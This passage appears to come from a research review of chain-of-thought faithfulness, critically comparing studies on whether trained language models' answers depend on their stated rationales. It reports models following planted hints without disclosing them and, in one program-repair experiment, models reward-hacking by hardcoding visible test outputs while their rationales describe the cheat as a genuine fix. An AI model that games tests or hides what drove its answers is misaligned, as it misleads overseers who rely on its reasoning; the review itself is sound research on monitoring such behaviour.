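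Dalton then tried to flip a carry inside the network, using sums in which this should change exactly one digit of the answer. None of the three methods worked reliably:

| Intervention | Measure | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the state along the probe's direction | Gain in log-odds of the new answer over random directions | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| Swap a learned subspace, after layer 7 | Pairs that gave the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
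| Patch the eight tokens before the column's calculation, at layer 27 | Pairs that gave the predicted answer | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The apparent improvement to 12.5 per cent is based on few pairs, eight out of 64 compared with one. In the SFT version, the swap also changed other digits more than a third of the time, so damage from the swap may partly explain that version's low rate.

The swaps may have failed because the prepared working stated the carry twice, at the end of the previous column's line and again just before the next column, so swapping one copy left the other unchanged. The patching experiment shows that choosing the best location from a small sample can be misleading. Dalton picked it from 93 combinations of layer and length, tested on 16 problems, and its effect was close to zero on 64 new ones.

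Dalton also patched states from the SFT version into the RLVR version and vice versa. In a small sample of 15 pairs of naturally written rationales, states from either version moved the target digit in the expected direction, and which version produced the states made almost no difference. This fits the probe results and gives no sign that later training changed how the network represents a carry.

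These experiments targeted one number within the working. Their failure doesn't show that the model ignores carries, and it is even weaker evidence about how much the model depends on the rationale as a whole.

### Qwen2.5 models and their distilled counterparts

Li, Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models with models of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026). They intervened on hidden states in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

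They took the direction d that the network's last step uses to score the correct answer's token, and edited the state h at the final token position by h ← h − α(d·h)d. The model then wrote a reply of up to 256 tokens, and they counted how often its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At 7 billion parameters, they report mean change rates of 12.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 16.1 per cent for the distilled model. At 32 billion, the rates were 11.7 and 16.7 per cent.

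Those means don't match the results they list for each layer. Averaging the four layers tested gives:

| Answers that changed between right and wrong | Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 13.8% | 8.0% | 11.3% | 20.0% |
| ProsQA (planning) | 7.3% | 31.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
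| Plain average | 8.0% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 19.2% |

The distilled models still have higher averages, but at 7 billion parameters the difference comes entirely from ProsQA. The 32-billion-parameter figures come from only 20 questions per test, so one question changes a score by 5 points at any layer.

The 7-billion-parameter pair isn't properly matched either. DeepSeek built its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematics, while the comparison model comes from the general Qwen2.5-7B.

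More importantly, the experiment doesn't isolate the rationale, because the edit is at the final position, which the question also influences. The network also uses the direction d to score the answer, so removing d should affect the answer however the model arrived at it.

The strength of the edit is another problem. Setting α to 1 removes the component along d, but Li and colleagues also tried 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At 10, the state ends up with minus nine times its original component. In one such case the reply became repetitions of "ump", a fragment of the answer. The distilled models write at length, so the limit of 256 tokens may also have cut them off before they reached an answer. Either effect would count as a change whenever the original answer was right.

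Li and colleagues also tracked when the right answer became readable from the hidden states. At 32 billion parameters, steps written after the answer had settled made up 57.6 per cent of mismatches between hidden states and text in Qwen2.5, and 37.4 per cent in the distilled model. This suggests that the distilled model writes fewer steps that contribute nothing to its answer. But a readable answer isn't necessarily the one the model will give, and the two smaller pairs of models showed no comparable shift.

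### RFEval: continuing from a planted flaw

Three studies that worked only with the text seem to disagree about which training makes answers depend more on the stated rationale. Han, Lee and Do (2026) found in *RFEval* that RLVR lowers scores on their measure of faithful reasoning. They began the model's reasoning with a flawed passage supporting a different answer and let the model continue. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law.

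A model scores on a problem if it meets two conditions. Its reasoning and answer have to agree, both in the ordinary run and after the flaw, unless the text openly explains a change of mind. And the flaw has to change the position taken in the reasoning or in the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems that met both, among those where the flawed passage contradicted the model's original reasoning:

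| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| SFT | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| RLVR without SFT | 58.74 | not tested |
| SFT, then RLVR | 46.32 | 50.93 |

The score falls by 14 points after RLVR in MiMo, a model from Xiaomi, and by 10 points in Olmo. Some of Olmo's drop may come from DPO, which its developers applied between the two stages. Applying RLVR directly to MiMo's base model barely changed the score, so RLVR doesn't always lower it.

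Han and colleagues suggest that RLVR rewards correct answers without requiring the reasoning to fit them. Their scoring rule allows a more favourable explanation. If a model spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, it scores zero because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position. Training that made a model better at catching mistakes would therefore lower its score, even though their appendix lists a self-correction as an example of a faithful response.

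The breakdown of failures in MiMo fits this explanation. The flaw changed nothing in about 37 per cent of all problems in the version trained with SFT and RLVR, compared with 16 per cent in the version trained with RLVR alone. Failures in which the text contradicted itself after the flaw were less common with both, at about 15 per cent compared with 22. There is no such breakdown for the version trained with SFT alone, so these figures can't show what RLVR added.

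### Random rationales and misleading prompts

Fu and colleagues concluded the opposite in September 2025, that RLVR improves the causal structure of reasoning. They replaced the rationale with a random one and measured the relative fall in accuracy. In a separate test, they kept the rationale and added a misleading remark to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. They call the structure ideal if the random rationale significantly lowers accuracy and the remark does not.

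After RLVR training on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had an ideal structure on four of six tasks, up from one. But the rationale's average effect fell slightly, from 61.2 to 58.7 per cent. The effect of the misleading remark also fell, from 7.5 to 5.5 per cent, so the model had mainly become harder to sway through the question.

The count of ideal structures also depends on a significance threshold. On LogiQA, a reading and logic test, the random rationale had almost the same effect before and after training, at 27.3 and 27.7 per cent. A small fall in the remark's effect, from 3.1 per cent (significant) to 1.9 per cent (not significant), was enough to make LogiQA's structure ideal.

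For SFT and DPO, Fu and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B:

| Average effect on accuracy | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rationale | 39.9% | 32.4% | 30.1% |
| Misleading remark | 36.9% | 39.4% | 19.7% |

DPO halved the remark's influence but left the rationale's influence at about its level after SFT. (The paper's text gives the rationale's effect after DPO as 0.138, but the results for the six tasks average 30.1 per cent.) In Olmo, by contrast, most of the increase in sensitivity to blocked attention came with DPO. The two studies differ in model, task and measure, so neither settles what preference training does.

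Distillation made little difference to structure in this study. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B each showed an ideal structure on three tasks, although the distilled model was more accurate.

### Answers before and after the rationale

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (August 2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that distilled models gave a final answer different from their initial one in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for instruction-tuned models and 24 per cent for models trained by reinforcement learning. They asked eight models for an answer before any reasoning, and again after each step of the rationale. The multiple-choice questions covered areas including common sense, law-school reasoning and graduate-level science.

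The experiment measured the probability of each model's final answer as the model received more of its own rationale. This probability often jumped near the end of the rationale in the distilled models, sometimes only at the last step, but stayed mostly flat in the instruction-tuned models except on difficult questions. The experiment did not change the rationale's content, so the results show what having the text adds, but not whether different text would have led to a different answer.

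Distilled models were also less certain before they started writing, so their answers had more room to change. They were trained on examples with long reasoning before the answer, so they may do poorly when asked to answer immediately. An initial answer that is close to a guess will often change regardless of how the model uses its rationale.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted hints, such as a professor's opinion, in the question. In some distilled models, confidence in the hinted answer rose during the rationale even when the rationale contained no mention of using the hint. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence started high and stayed high, even when the rationale did mention using the hint. So a kind of training can make rationales more influential without making them more faithful, or more faithful without making them more influential.

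### Whether different definitions explain the conflict

For RLVR, different definitions explain most of the conflict. Fu and colleagues count resistance to a misleading prompt as an improvement, and Han and colleagues count resistance to a misleading rationale as a failure. A model that simply became harder to mislead would do better in one study and worse in the other. Their results look much more alike when the comparison includes only what happens after someone supplies a bad rationale:

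| Effect of a bad rationale | After SFT or instruction tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B: relative fall in accuracy | 61.2% | 58.7% |
| Han and colleagues, MiMo-7B: score | 60.05 | 46.32 |
| Han and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B: score | 61.38 | 50.93 |
| Dalton, Olmo-3-7B: wrong rationales followed | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

All four comparisons suggest that the rationale has somewhat less influence after RLVR, but two of the differences are well within the range expected by chance or close to it, and the RFEval score also includes consistency. None of the comparisons distinguishes a model that ignored the bad text from one that read and rejected it. Dalton's attention-blocking results are evidence against the first explanation, since the RLVR version reacted at least as strongly as the SFT version when it lost access to parts of its rationale.

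Fu and colleagues and Lewis-Lim and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so the choice of models can't explain their disagreement about distillation. But they measured different things. A model may need to write a rationale to find an answer, and so often change its answer after writing one, without being any more likely than another model to follow a random rationale.

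The two studies also defined the rationale differently. Reasoning models write a long passage of thinking and then a shorter explanation before the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues treated the thinking as the rationale. Fu and colleagues replaced either the thinking or the explanation with random text and kept the other, so the model could still take the answer from the part that remained. Instruction-tuned models have no separate thinking to take the answer from, so the test is harder for the distilled model to pass and could hide a real increase in dependence. Repeating the test with both parts replaced would show whether it does.

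A similar distinction applies to QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues found an ideal structure on five of six tasks, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models trained this way rarely change their initial answer. Both findings can be true if the model can answer without its rationale but still follows a random one when given one.

Fu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at several points during its RLVR training, and the effect of a random rationale on LogiQA went from 27 per cent to 0, then to 35 and back to 28. These swings within one training run are larger than most of the differences between kinds of training in these studies. Fu and colleagues' comparison of RLVR with instruction tuning rests on a single run of this model, and the other studies mostly compare released models, with one run of each.

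None of the five studies patched the hidden states of a whole rationale, which would allow the most direct comparison of the training methods. The Olmo versions would suit this experiment because they share a design and a starting point. An experimenter could give all three the same pairs of rationales, patch every rationale position at each layer in turn, and subtract the effect of a control patch at the same positions. Attributing a difference to SFT, DPO or RLVR in general would still require several training runs per method, which would take far more compute than the patching.

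## Training a model to depend on its rationale

RLVR usually rewards only the answer and its format, so two responses with the same answer earn the same reward even if their rationales differ. If the model got the right answer directly from the question, without using its rationale, training makes it more likely to answer that way again and to write similar rationales.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked two properties of Qwen2.5-3B's rationales while training it on 40 types of computer-generated puzzle. They measured "causal importance" by cutting the rationale off after each token and comparing the final answer's probability at that point with its probability after the full text. They measured "sufficiency" by giving the rationale to another model and checking whether it reached the same answer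 with and without the question. During RLVR, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 types and sufficiency on 17.

They then trained the model on the same tasks to answer directly, with no rationale. The version that wrote rationales was on average 5 points less accurate than the direct version on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate where either had ended high. RLVR seems to leave the rationale with little effect on the answer mainly on tasks that the model can learn to do without one.

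### Rewarding the rationale's effect

One way to make a model depend more on its rationale is to include a measure of that dependence in the training reward. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded causal importance as well as correct answers, causal importance rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Sufficiency generally rose too. This gain is more convincing because the reward did not target sufficiency, but it shows only that another model can use the text.

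The same reward did badly in a later study. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle with several different rewards, always on top of the reward for a correct answer:

| Extra reward | Average rationale | Informative steps | Accuracy on unseen puzzles | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 tokens | 52% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer changes when the text is cut short | 350 tokens | 41% | 34.2% | 4.8% |
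| Causal importance | 316 tokens | 31% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer less likely when steps are shuffled | 1,762 tokens | 54% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The second and third rewards are both higher when removing text affects the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues think the model learned to earn them by writing little that was useful, which leaves its answer close to a guess and easy to change. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but anyone who rewards a measure of dependence needs to check the rationales after training.

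Their own reward, in the last row, keeps every step and changes only the order. For a rationale s, it is based on

F = ℓ(s) − average of ℓ(shuffled s),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer. Among correct responses to the same problem, those with a higher F earn more.

A frozen copy of the model, saved before training, computes ℓ, so the reward trains the model to write rationales whose order affects that copy. This doesn't establish whether the trained model depends more on its own text, and neither accuracy nor acknowledged hints can show whether it does. Dalton's swaps addressed the same distinction between the model that writes a rationale and the model that reads it.

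Neither of those tests involves shuffling, so both are at least independent of the objective. In the hint test, the experimenters add a suggested answer to the question, keep the cases in which the model's answer changes, and have a second model judge whether the rationale mentions the hint's influence. The test changes the question rather than the rationale, so it measures whether the rationale discloses the hint's influence more than how much the answer depends on the rationale.

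Although accuracy improved, the model trained on shuffled steps followed hints 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent after training on correct answers alone. It also declined fewer of the questions it should have declined. It acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed. But if the rates of following and acknowledging hints were measured on the same questions, it followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 14 per cent of cases (0.218 × 0.66), up from about 11 per cent (0.139 × 0.81).

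### A reward for steps that matter

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, proposed a more direct reward. During training, their method drops a random step from the rationale, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if it doesn't. To help preserve dependence on the rationale, a second version also sets a minimum for V, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer's probabilities with and without the dropped step.

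They tried this on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 200 school arithmetic problems. The average reward was −0.34 with correctness alone, −0.14 with the step reward and −0.13 with the safeguard added. They conclude that training can directly optimise a model's dependence on its steps.

These figures can't support that conclusion. The methods optimised different signals, so their average rewards may not be on the same scale. Basu and Chakraborty report neither accuracy after training nor the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, which the method was built to increase. They acknowledge that they still have to measure this share, and at a larger scale.

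The only relevant figure they report is discouraging. V, their proxy for how necessary each reasoning step is, stayed at 0.0000035 throughout the 50 training steps. Dropping a reasoning step therefore made almost no difference to the answer's probabilities, even under the method designed to make it matter. The safeguard also had no effect, because its floor was −0.05 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative.

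### Changing the update instead of the reward

A reward for dependence invites the model to look for cheap ways to earn it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the network learns from it. They want information to travel from the question to the rationale and from there to the answer, and they measure three properties:

| Property | Requirement | Main measure |
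|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone determines the answer | Another model's uncertainty (entropy) about the answer after reading only the rationale |
| Direct dependence, which should be low | Given the rationale, the question adds nothing | Share of the answer's sensitivity that falls on the question's tokens |
| Necessity | Changing the rationale changes the answer | Share of the answer's sensitivity that falls on the rationale's tokens |

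The answer's sensitivity to a token t, written gₜ, is the length of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's input vector. It is roughly how much a tiny change to the vector could affect the answer. The direct-dependence score is the sum of gₜ over the question's tokens divided by its sum over the whole text. The necessity score is the same ratio with the rationale's tokens in the numerator.

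The two scores and the answer's own share add up to one, so when direct dependence falls, necessity usually rises. Both scores also depend on length. If every token is equally sensitive and the answer is short enough to ignore, a 100-token question accounts for half the total when the rationale is also 100 tokens long, but only a quarter when the rationale is 300 tokens long. A model could therefore improve both scores just by writing a longer rationale.

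Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model 54.3 per cent. The measures in the table all ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. An alternative measure of necessity, which compares the answer's probabilities with and without attention to the rationale, reversed the ranking. But with only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

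The four training changes all apply during the update, after the model has written its responses and received its rewards:

| Change | What happens during the update |
|---|---|
| Update Mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the question |
| Gradient Mask | They can attend to it, but the update gets no signal through those links |
| CoT Gradient | Only the rationale's positions contribute directly to changes in the weights |
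| FACT | A small disturbance, chosen to increase the loss, alters the question's hidden states, which makes the question a less reliable source |

For CoT Gradient, each linear step of the network, Y = XW + b, becomes

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b,

where m is 1 at the rationale's positions and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies position by position, and sg(W) has the same value as W but counts as a constant when the computer works out the gradient. Y itself doesn't change. Only the learning does.

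None of the four restricts the model after training. The model can still attend to the question when it answers, so any dependence on the rationale must come from what it learned.

### Hinted arithmetic

The main experiment trained Gemma3-1B on multiplication and division problems. Each problem included a remark that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The guess was right three-quarters of the time, so a model could reach about that accuracy by always copying it, without doing any arithmetic.

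Ordinary reinforcement learning ended up near that level. The model followed wrong hints more often as training went on, while its rationales seldom contained the hinted number. All four changes made the number appear much more often in the rationales. Most of them still levelled off near 75 per cent, so they made the model's reliance on hints visible without removing it. CoT Gradient was the exception and was clearly more accurate than the others on problems with a wrong hint.

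Counting how often the hinted number appears is a loose test of whether the model admits using the hint, because a correct calculation also ends in that number when the hint is right. Some of the increase could therefore come from better calculation rather than more open admissions.

A second test is much closer to the interventions in the rest of this field, and the training objective did not include it. Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the question or in the rationale, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random. They measured how far each edit moved the answer's probabilities, and combined the two divergences:

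(effect of the edit in the rationale − effect of the edit in the question) / (sum of the two effects).

The score ranges from −1, when only the question affects the answer, to 1, when only the rationale does. It became increasingly negative under ordinary training, but stayed near or above zero for all three kinds of edit with CoT Gradient, Gradient Mask and Update Mask. FACT helped less consistently.

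This is the best evidence in these studies that training can shift a model's dependence from the question to the rationale. But a score near zero means that the two copies of the hint matter equally, so the hint in the question still affects the answer directly. Like the CoT Mediation Index, the score is a ratio and doesn't show whether either effect is large. A rationale that never mentions the hint also contains nothing to edit. If the average includes such cases, they would lower the score for ordinary training regardless of what the model's answers depended on.

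In a test on harder mathematics, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without any hints, using either ordinary reinforcement learning or CoT Gradient, and the two versions were equally accurate. When the researchers then added wrong hints, both versions followed them about equally often. Mentions of the hint became rarer over ordinary training, but with CoT Gradient the rationale contained the hinted value in about 90 per cent of the cases in which the model followed the hint. Update Mask and Gradient Mask rule out the usual fast implementation of attention, so they needed too much computation to try at this size.

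### Closing the direct route at inference

A stricter approach blocks the route from question to answer every time the model is used. In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues do this with the attention mask described earlier and also fine-tune the model on three kinds of altered examples. One pairs a question with a rationale for a different answer, one adds a misleading cue to the question but keeps the correct rationale, and one removes the question. The model learns only the answers from these examples, so it doesn't learn to write bad rationales.

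They tested the mask and the training separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult school science questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the rationale | Answer follows an opposing rationale | Answer changes with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2% | 13.6% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 18.8% |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 97.8% | 2.8% |
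| Both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |

The mask alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine questions, and the training more than made up for the loss. Accuracy doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle here, at least on questions whose rationales tend to restate the important details. The mask should lower accuracy more when the rationale leaves out a detail needed to answer the question.

The mask largely guarantees the gains in dependence, which makes them less impressive. When the question is hidden and dots replace the rationale, the model has little besides the answer options on which to base its answer. Training without the mask raised the dependence score by only 0.4 points, so the model hardly learned to depend on its rationale. The original model already followed an opposing rationale 97 per cent of the time, so it didn't need to learn to follow one either.

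For true-or-false questions, the mask has to leave the statement visible because the model needs it to answer. With the full method, the share of these cases in which Llama's answer changed with the question rose from 38 to 48 per cent.

### Whether gains carry over to other tests

Most of these studies report improvement on one or two chosen measures. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically studied how training on one measure affects the others. For each question, they sampled several rationales, scored them on the target measure, and trained the model either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst through direct preference optimisation. They repeated this for three models and several measures.

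Four of the measures edit the rationale: cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with filler. Training on one of these measures improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If training had no effect on the other measures, about 36 of each 72 would improve by chance. Models trained to react to added mistakes did worse on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model does well on the mistake test by changing its answer, but on the rewording test by keeping it.

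A fifth measure changes the network instead of the text. The experimenter trains the model to forget the content of one step and checks whether its answer changes. Training towards this measure improved the text-based scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. The improvements were small, averaging about 0.02 or less across all the training runs on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points on the science questions and barely changed on the logic questions.

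A result on the measure used in training is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the model's dependence on its rationale has changed in general. None of these studies patched the rationale's hidden states before and after training. Doing so would test dependence by a different method from both the rewards and the text edits.

### Dependence without explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the decision. Forcing the answer to depend on the rationale's positions meets neither requirement by itself.

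The results with dots in the masking experiment suggest why. With both the mask and the training, the answer stayed the same in about 38 per cent of cases when dots replaced every word of the rationale, compared with about 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The dots' positions can still attend to the question and may have passed some information about it to the answer, as the commentary's positions could in the Go experiment.

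Making a model's answer depend on its rationale doesn't guarantee that the rationale explains the answer either. In another experiment by Jia and colleagues, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by listing the test inputs with their expected outputs, and they continued to do so under all four training changes. The rationales often revealed the cheating after training with CoT Gradient, Update Mask or FACT, but almost never after ordinary training.

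But the researchers counted a rationale as revealing if it contained the list itself. In the revealing rationales they print, the model writes that the program misreads its input or fails on unusual cases, gives the cheating code as the corrected version, and then repeats that code as its answer. An overseer who reads only rationales would catch the code, which is a real gain, but the rationales still present it as a repair.

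## What a large or a small effect means

Effect size alone doesn't show whether a rationale is faithful or decorative, meaning text that the model writes but doesn't use. If patching a rationale changes the answer in 80 per cent of cases, the rationale is influential, but it is faithful only if it also describes accurately how the model reached the answer. A rationale may not be decorative even if patching changes the answer in only 5 per cent of cases, because a model can use its own rationale and still keep its answer when given someone else's.

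### A large effect from one line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and corrupted the final third of each solution. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the sentence that stated the answer, kept all the reasoning, and repeated the corruption on the same 300 problems, the model's accuracy fell by 4 points.

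In another test, Garcia paired correct working with a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63 to 100 per cent of cases. The rate was 30 per cent for Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and about 1 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. A small model can therefore show a very large effect while making little use of the earlier steps. Those steps may still matter when a model writes its own solution, since Garcia found that models had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Before attributing a large effect to the steps, an experimenter should check that it remains when the stated answer is removed.

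### Rationales that carry a hint without mentioning it

Even when the steps affect the answer, they may leave out what prompted them. In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava added hints to multiple-choice questions. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, a metadata tag containing the option, and black squares marking the option. Using only rationales that didn't mention the hint, they measured the mediated effect, which comes through the rationale alone.

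The professor's remark had a mediated effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, and every 95 per cent interval excluded zero. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata tag, while the mediated effect was generally larger for the black squares.

The printed examples show how a rationale can pass on a hint's influence without giving the reader any sign of the hint. In one, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear, which supports the hinted option. In another, it leaves out glaciers and grasslands, which it had considered when it had no hint.

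Some of the effect may be the copying that Garcia describes, because a rationale written under a hint can state the hinted answer. The result also doesn't hold for the metadata tag in Qwen3-32B, where the mediated effect was negative, so the rationale made the hinted answer less likely. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* illustrates a case where a hint changes the answer but leaves the rationale almost the same. The hint then influences the answer directly, and patching the rationale would largely miss that influence.

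### Influence at whitespace and question words

The influence of a hint need not be located at meaningful words. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two models whether the narrator of a personal story was in the wrong. In half of the runs, the user added that they thought the narrator was. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent in a distilled DeepSeek model and from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent in Gemma-4-E4B. In samples of 500 responses, 113 from the DeepSeek model explicitly acknowledged the suggestion, but only 4 from Gemma did.

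To find where the suggestion influenced the response, the researchers kept the response fixed word for word, ran it with and without the suggestion, and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. They also trained a small network to reproduce the difference by editing the hidden states, and looked at which edits mattered most. In Gemma, 29.5 per cent of indentation tokens ranked among the top 5 per cent of positions.

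They then tested this finding by patching the original models. They swapped hidden states between the two runs at the question words and at filler tokens, which were whitespace in Gemma and line breaks and punctuation in the DeepSeek model. This removed 16.2 per cent of the difference in Gemma and 19.3 per cent in the DeepSeek model. Patching these positions removed 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the difference as patching an equal number of random positions.

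Im and colleagues call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, though more than 80 per cent of the difference remained. Their measure also covers the wording of the whole response, so it doesn't show what share of the effect on the final answer passed through these positions. This is still a problem for anyone who patches a whole rationale, because the patch includes the indentation and line breaks, and the experimenter may credit the words with an effect that came from the whitespace. Patching the filler tokens separately would show how much they contribute.

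### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava interpret their own results more favourably, arguing that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete but otherwise true. The mediated effect supports part of this view, since it shows that the text helped produce the answer and wasn't just a justification written afterwards.

They also reasoned that if a model omits a hint only because it is summarising, some of its other attempts should mention it. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k responses does so is

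faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's remark, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two hints, it barely rose in these small models.

A rising curve is weak evidence for Zaman and Srivastava's view, because faithful@k can never fall as k grows. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 10 per cent of its responses would score 0.81 at k = 16. They answer that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But the growth would differ if the rate of mentions differed between hints, and a rate near zero would give a nearly flat curve.

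Their measurements of how often rationales mention the hint are also unreliable. Compared with human annotators, the language model that looked for mentions missed 69 per cent of them, and it wrongly reported a mention in 11 per cent of the rationales that had none. At that rate, false reports alone could raise faithful@16 to about 0.85. The flat curves show that false reports were less common for at least some hints, but such errors may explain part of the rise with the professor's remark. The mediation results are more reliable, and so is the comparison with filler, which the researchers repeated on rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

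*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also calls an omitted hint "incompleteness", but counts it as a type of unfaithfulness. One of its measures tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a related question, which seems the right test for an overseer. Suppose a hint moves the answer from C to B, and the rationale argues for B without mentioning the hint. The reader will wrongly expect the model to choose B without the hint as well, even if the model did use the written steps. Calling the rationale incomplete is a fair defence of those steps, but it doesn't make the rationale safe to rely on.

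Estimates of how often models acknowledge hints depend heavily on the type of hint and on the judge. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model used as a judge classified 79.4 per cent of hints involving unethical information as acknowledged in the rationale, but only 35.5 per cent of hints that appealed to consistency. For hints that invited flattery, the same judge classified 53.9 per cent as acknowledged, while another classification method put the figure at 97.3 per cent.

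Models seem less likely to leave a hint out of their rationale when using the hint takes work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models, all of which sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them. When using the hint took several steps, the rate of following it without mentioning it was little higher than expected without a hint, except in Qwen3.5-122B. When a model needs its rationale to work something out, the rationale therefore has less room to omit what is being worked out.

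### A model that rejects wrong rationales but uses its own

A small effect can also mislead. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two actions in simulated household tasks, one from an expert and one from the model before training. The model wrote its own reasoning, but the reward depended on the chosen action and its format.

The researchers then tested the model on 400 new pairs of actions. For each pair, the model chose once with its own rationale, once with an empty one, and once after the researchers inserted a plausible rationale for the worse action as if the model had written it.

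| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with its own rationale | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Accuracy with no rationale | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Accuracy after a wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Choices that followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The first two rows suggest that the model's own rationale mattered more after training. Removing it made no clear difference to accuracy before training, but lowered accuracy by 5.75 points, or 23 of the 400 pairs, after training. The follow rate alone would suggest that the rationale mattered far less, because the trained model usually resisted bad reasoning, whereas the untrained model followed it.

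The loss of 5.75 points is modest. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. Some of the loss may have occurred because the model had learned the task by writing a rationale every time, so an empty one was unfamiliar.

The fall in the follow rate needs a baseline too. With its own rationale, the untrained model failed to choose the expert's action in 55 per cent of cases, and it must sometimes have picked the action that the wrong rationale supported. The trained model failed in only 13.5 per cent. If all these failures were the action that the wrong rationale supported, that rationale added only 27 points to the follow rate before training and 15 after it. The wrong rationale also still lowered the trained model's accuracy by 36 points. In 21 per cent of cases the trained model chose neither the expert's action nor the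 one the wrong rationale supported, and the follow rate doesn't count these cases.

### The same sentence at different levels of confidence

The size of an effect also depends on when the experimenter intervenes. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its rationale at various points and made it choose a direction immediately. They then added a sentence stating that its second-choice direction was the correct move, and made it choose again.

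| Probability of the move it would finally make | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. The model also tends to be more confident later in its rationale. Adjusting for position made the link between confidence and resistance much weaker but did not eliminate it.

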